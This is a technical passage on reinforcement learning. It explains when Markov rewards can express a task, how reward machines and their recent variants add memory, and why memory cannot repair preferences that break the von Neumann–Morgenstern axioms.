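Many goals need much less memory. Without added memory, no Markov reward expresses the task of playing music in exactly one of two rooms, because whether a robot should play music in one room depends on what it does in the other. Suppose the robot alternates between a north room and a south room, starting in the north. In the south room, the state includes one bit that records whether the robot has just played music in the north. The following rewards then express the task.

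| State | Reward for music | Reward for quiet |
|---|---|---|
| North | 0 | 0 |
| South, after music | 0 | 1 |
| South, after quiet | 1 | 0 |

With γ = 1/2, playing music in only one room has a return of ½ + ⅛ + … = 2/3, whichever room it is. Playing music in both rooms or neither has a return of 0.

With the bit in the state, both acceptable policies follow the same rule in the south, which is to do the opposite of what the robot did in the north, so they differ only in their action in the north. A robot that tosses a coin in the north each time and then does the opposite in the south is also optimal. If the designer wants the music to stay in the same room, the robot has to remember more than this bit.

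Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *Expressing Non-Markov Reward to a Markov Agent*, address the general problem of giving a history-dependent reward to an agent that responds only to its current state. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward (Extended Abstract)* suggests using the linear program for finding rewards as a diagnostic. If the program finds no reward for a task, the state may lack information the task requires. But the program also finds no reward for a task about what the robot would do in a room it never enters, and remembering the past doesn't help there.

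### Reward machines

Reward machines, which Rodrigo Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced in 2018, provide this kind of memory for longer tasks. In *Rewarding Behaviors* (1996), Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove had already published an algorithm that converts a decision process with certain history-dependent rewards into an equivalent MDP.

A reward machine is a finite automaton, a device with finitely many internal states that changes state in response to events. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) defines it by four components:

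- a finite set U of machine states;
- an initial machine state u₀;
- a function that gives the next machine state from the current one and the latest events;
- a function that gives the reward from the same information.

A separate labelling function specifies which events happen on each move in the environment.

*Reward Machines* (2020) uses the example of an office robot that must get coffee and then take it to the office without walking into the decorations.

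| Machine state | Event | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀: no coffee | Reaches the coffee | u₁ | 0 |
| u₀: no coffee | Reaches the office, or nothing happens | u₀ | 0 |
| u₁: has coffee | Reaches the office | End | 1 |
| u₁: has coffee | Reaches the coffee, or nothing happens | u₁ | 0 |
| u₀ or u₁ | Hits a decoration | End | 0 |

The same move into the office has a reward of 0 in u₀ and 1 in u₁. The reward becomes Markov if the agent's state consists of its position and the machine state. A grid of 100 squares has 200 such combinations before the task ends, whereas there are about a trillion possible sequences of 20 moves in four directions. *Learning Non-Markovian Reward Models in MDPs* (2020) shows that an agent needs no memory beyond the machine state to act optimally, for both discounted and long-run average reward.

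The machine can also speed up learning. An agent that knows the machine can work out what reward a move would have brought in any machine state. If it enters the office without coffee, it can also update its estimate for entering with coffee. If nobody supplies the machine, the agent has to discover what to remember. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019) describes algorithms for this, using the example of a robot that is rewarded for bringing coffee only if someone has asked for it and hasn't yet received it.

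A reward machine can express a reward that depends only on which regular expressions in a finite list match the history. A regular expression is a pattern built from sequences, alternatives and repetition, such as "coffee, then anything, then the office".

A finite machine cannot count without limit. Suppose the agent should see event A any number of times and then event B the same number of times. If a machine has k states, at least two of the k + 1 counts of A from 0 to k must leave it in the same state. From then on it gives the same rewards after both counts, although they require different numbers of Bs.

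### Recent kinds of reward machine

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 extend reward machines. *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) adds a stack, a memory in which the last item stored is the first to come out. The machine can then reward a robot for closing any number of doors in the reverse of the order in which it opened them. Describing this task requires a deterministic context-free language, a broader class of patterns than regular expressions can describe.

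*Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli, 2025) uses monitors, which are programs that check events against a specification as they happen. These monitors can store and compare numbers, so a single specification covers the counting task for every number of As. The monitor may then have infinitely many states, and if it does, learning with a table of values is no longer guaranteed to succeed.

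In one of their experiments, a square on a grid showed a number N, and the agent then had to visit B once, C once and D N times. The monitor-based agent learned the task for every N from 1 to 10, while two methods based on counting reward automata failed when N was above 3. Donnelly and colleagues had defined those automata only for N up to 3, so the result shows how much each method needs a designer to specify in advance, not what counters can compute. For N up to 3, the faster of the two automata methods learned more quickly than the monitor-based one.

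Another experiment, with N fixed at 1, tested whether the agent needs access to the memory. Agents that could observe the monitor's state learned the task within 1,000 episodes. Agents using an earlier system, which hid the monitor's state, didn't learn reliably, because the same move to C was sometimes right and sometimes wrong for no reason they could observe. Donnelly and colleagues also gave some agents a bonus each time the monitor advanced, which generally sped up learning. Such bonuses can change which policy is best unless they amount to potential shaping on the combined state.

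*Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (Krug and Neider, 2026) removes the labelling function. Each of the machine's transitions has a condition on the raw state, such as "x is at least 5 and below 6", so a designer doesn't have to program an event detector for every environment. An ordinary machine could express the same rewards with a suitable labelling function. In one task, a robot earned rewards of 1, 2 and 10 for visiting two offices in order and then returning to its starting point. On a discrete grid, agents with either kind of machine performed identically and reached the best possible score. In continuous environments they did well but not optimally. A neural network that had no machine but received the last 100 states did worse, although those states should have included every step that mattered.

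Krug and Neider's system can also infer the machine from observed rewards. When its current machine gives the wrong rewards for some sequences, the system searches for the smallest machine that fits those sequences. On the grid, it found machines that gave the correct rewards on every sequence that could occur. In the continuous version, when the system also had to find the conditions, it placed one boundary at about 4.99995 instead of 5, so the inferred machine was slightly wrong.

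In *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines*, Corazza, Gavran and Neider (2025, extending a 2022 paper) model noisy rewards by having each transition give a probability distribution over rewards instead of a single number. In one example, a miner has to find equipment, then ore, and then a market where prices vary. They prove that two machines lead to the same optimal policy if their expected rewards are equal after every sequence of events. An ordinary machine that gives the average rewards would therefore work just as well for a risk-neutral agent, but not for one that cares about the spread of returns.

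The benefit comes when the agent has to infer the machine. An earlier inference method treated random variation as part of the task, built larger and larger machines, and ran out of time. The new method found an optimal policy in both the mining task and a farming task. A third method, which repeated each sequence and averaged the rewards, did worse than the new one. It got stuck in the farming task because the same sequence rarely happened twice. The new method must be given a limit on the noise in advance. Without noise, all three methods performed equally well.

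### Deriving the memory from a preference

The designer of a reward machine usually starts with a reward. Haskell (2026), in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, starts with a preference and works out what a person has to remember. The person consumes an amount c in each of a fixed number of periods, while a physical state changes by chance. The preference ranks pairs (h,f), where h is a history and f is a plan for the remaining periods, and it can compare pairs with different histories. It has to satisfy six axioms:

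1. The ranking is complete and transitive.
2. The ranking is continuous, so small changes in a history or plan can't cause sudden jumps.
3. If one plan is at least as good as another in every state that could come next, and both begin with the same consumption, it is at least as good now.
4. In the last period, the ranking agrees with a given value for each complete history.
5. Consuming more now is strictly better if it leaves the utility of what follows unchanged.
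6. Current consumption doesn't affect how the person ranks gambles over later utility.

Haskell also assumes that each gamble over later utility has a sure equivalent that some available plan can deliver, along with some conditions on how these equivalents behave. The utility of consuming c and then following plan g then has the form

U(h,(c,g)) = W(h, c, M(h, U')),

where U' lists the utility of following g from each possible next state. M combines this list into a single number, and W combines that number with current consumption. Both may depend on the whole history.

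To reduce the history to a smaller state, Haskell merges two histories if they meet three conditions:

- They end in the same physical state.
- The person is indifferent between them when the same plan follows both, for every plan.
- They still meet these conditions after any further period that is the same for both.

Under the same axioms and assumptions, the formula still holds when merged histories replace full ones. Haskell also proves that this is the smallest memory that works, because any other memory that reproduces the same utilities and updates itself from one period to the next must make at least the same distinctions. For planning, the options available to the person must also depend only on the reduced state. If an old debt limits what they can spend, the state must include it even if they don't otherwise care about it.

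Suppose someone's utility is the square root of their total earnings, and they judge future earnings by the utility they add. Earning 3 and then 7 leads to the same reduced state as earning 7 and then 3, because the total is 10 either way. Having earned 0 and having earned 10 are different states, because another 2 adds 1.41 to utility after 0 but only 0.30 after 10. The person therefore has to remember their total earnings, but not the individual payments.

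The reduced state can still be larger than the person needs to make choices. With an undiscounted exponential utility, past earnings never affect a choice. But earning another 2 adds less utility after earning 10 than after earning 0, so under the same way of judging future earnings, Haskell's method assigns the two histories to separate states.

The theorem doesn't guarantee a reward either, because M could be something other than an expected value, such as a risk-averse certainty equivalent. The formula gives ordinary rewards and discounts only if M is the expected value and W is a reward plus a multiple of M.

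### What memory can and cannot repair

A preference over lotteries over histories can be represented by a reward on some enlarged state if and only if it satisfies the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. If it does, r(t;h) is such a reward. The axioms are necessary because each history has a single return, whatever the state records, and ranking lotteries by expected return always satisfies them. Adding memory to the state can therefore yield a Markov reward when a preference fails only memorylessness, but not when it violates completeness, continuity or independence.

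Suppose an agent has one portion of food a day for two days, and the goal is for both a cat and a dog to eat. If the state records which animal ate on the first day, a Markov reward for feeding the other animal on the second day expresses this goal. *Remembering to Be Fair* (2023) develops this approach for more general fairness objectives, and notes that the memory could store how much each person has received so far.

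If there is only one portion and the goal is to give both animals an equal chance of it, memory doesn't help. Preferring a coin toss to feeding either animal for certain violates independence, and the agent has no relevant past to remember.

A failure of continuity is just as hard to repair. Suppose someone would rather take 10 euros than accept any chance of a fatal crash, however small, to get 50. If the rewards are 50, 10 and −1,000,000 for a crash, the agent accepts the gamble whenever the chance of a crash is below about 1 in 25,000. A larger penalty lowers this threshold but can't reduce it to zero, and adding a record of past trips to the state doesn't change that.

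An agent with incomplete preferences can avoid a bad series of exchanges by remembering the options it has already given up, but this memory doesn't make it possible for a reward to represent those preferences. Any reward still ranks one of a happier policy and a more just policy above the other or makes them exactly equal, and neither represents a person who finds them incomparable.
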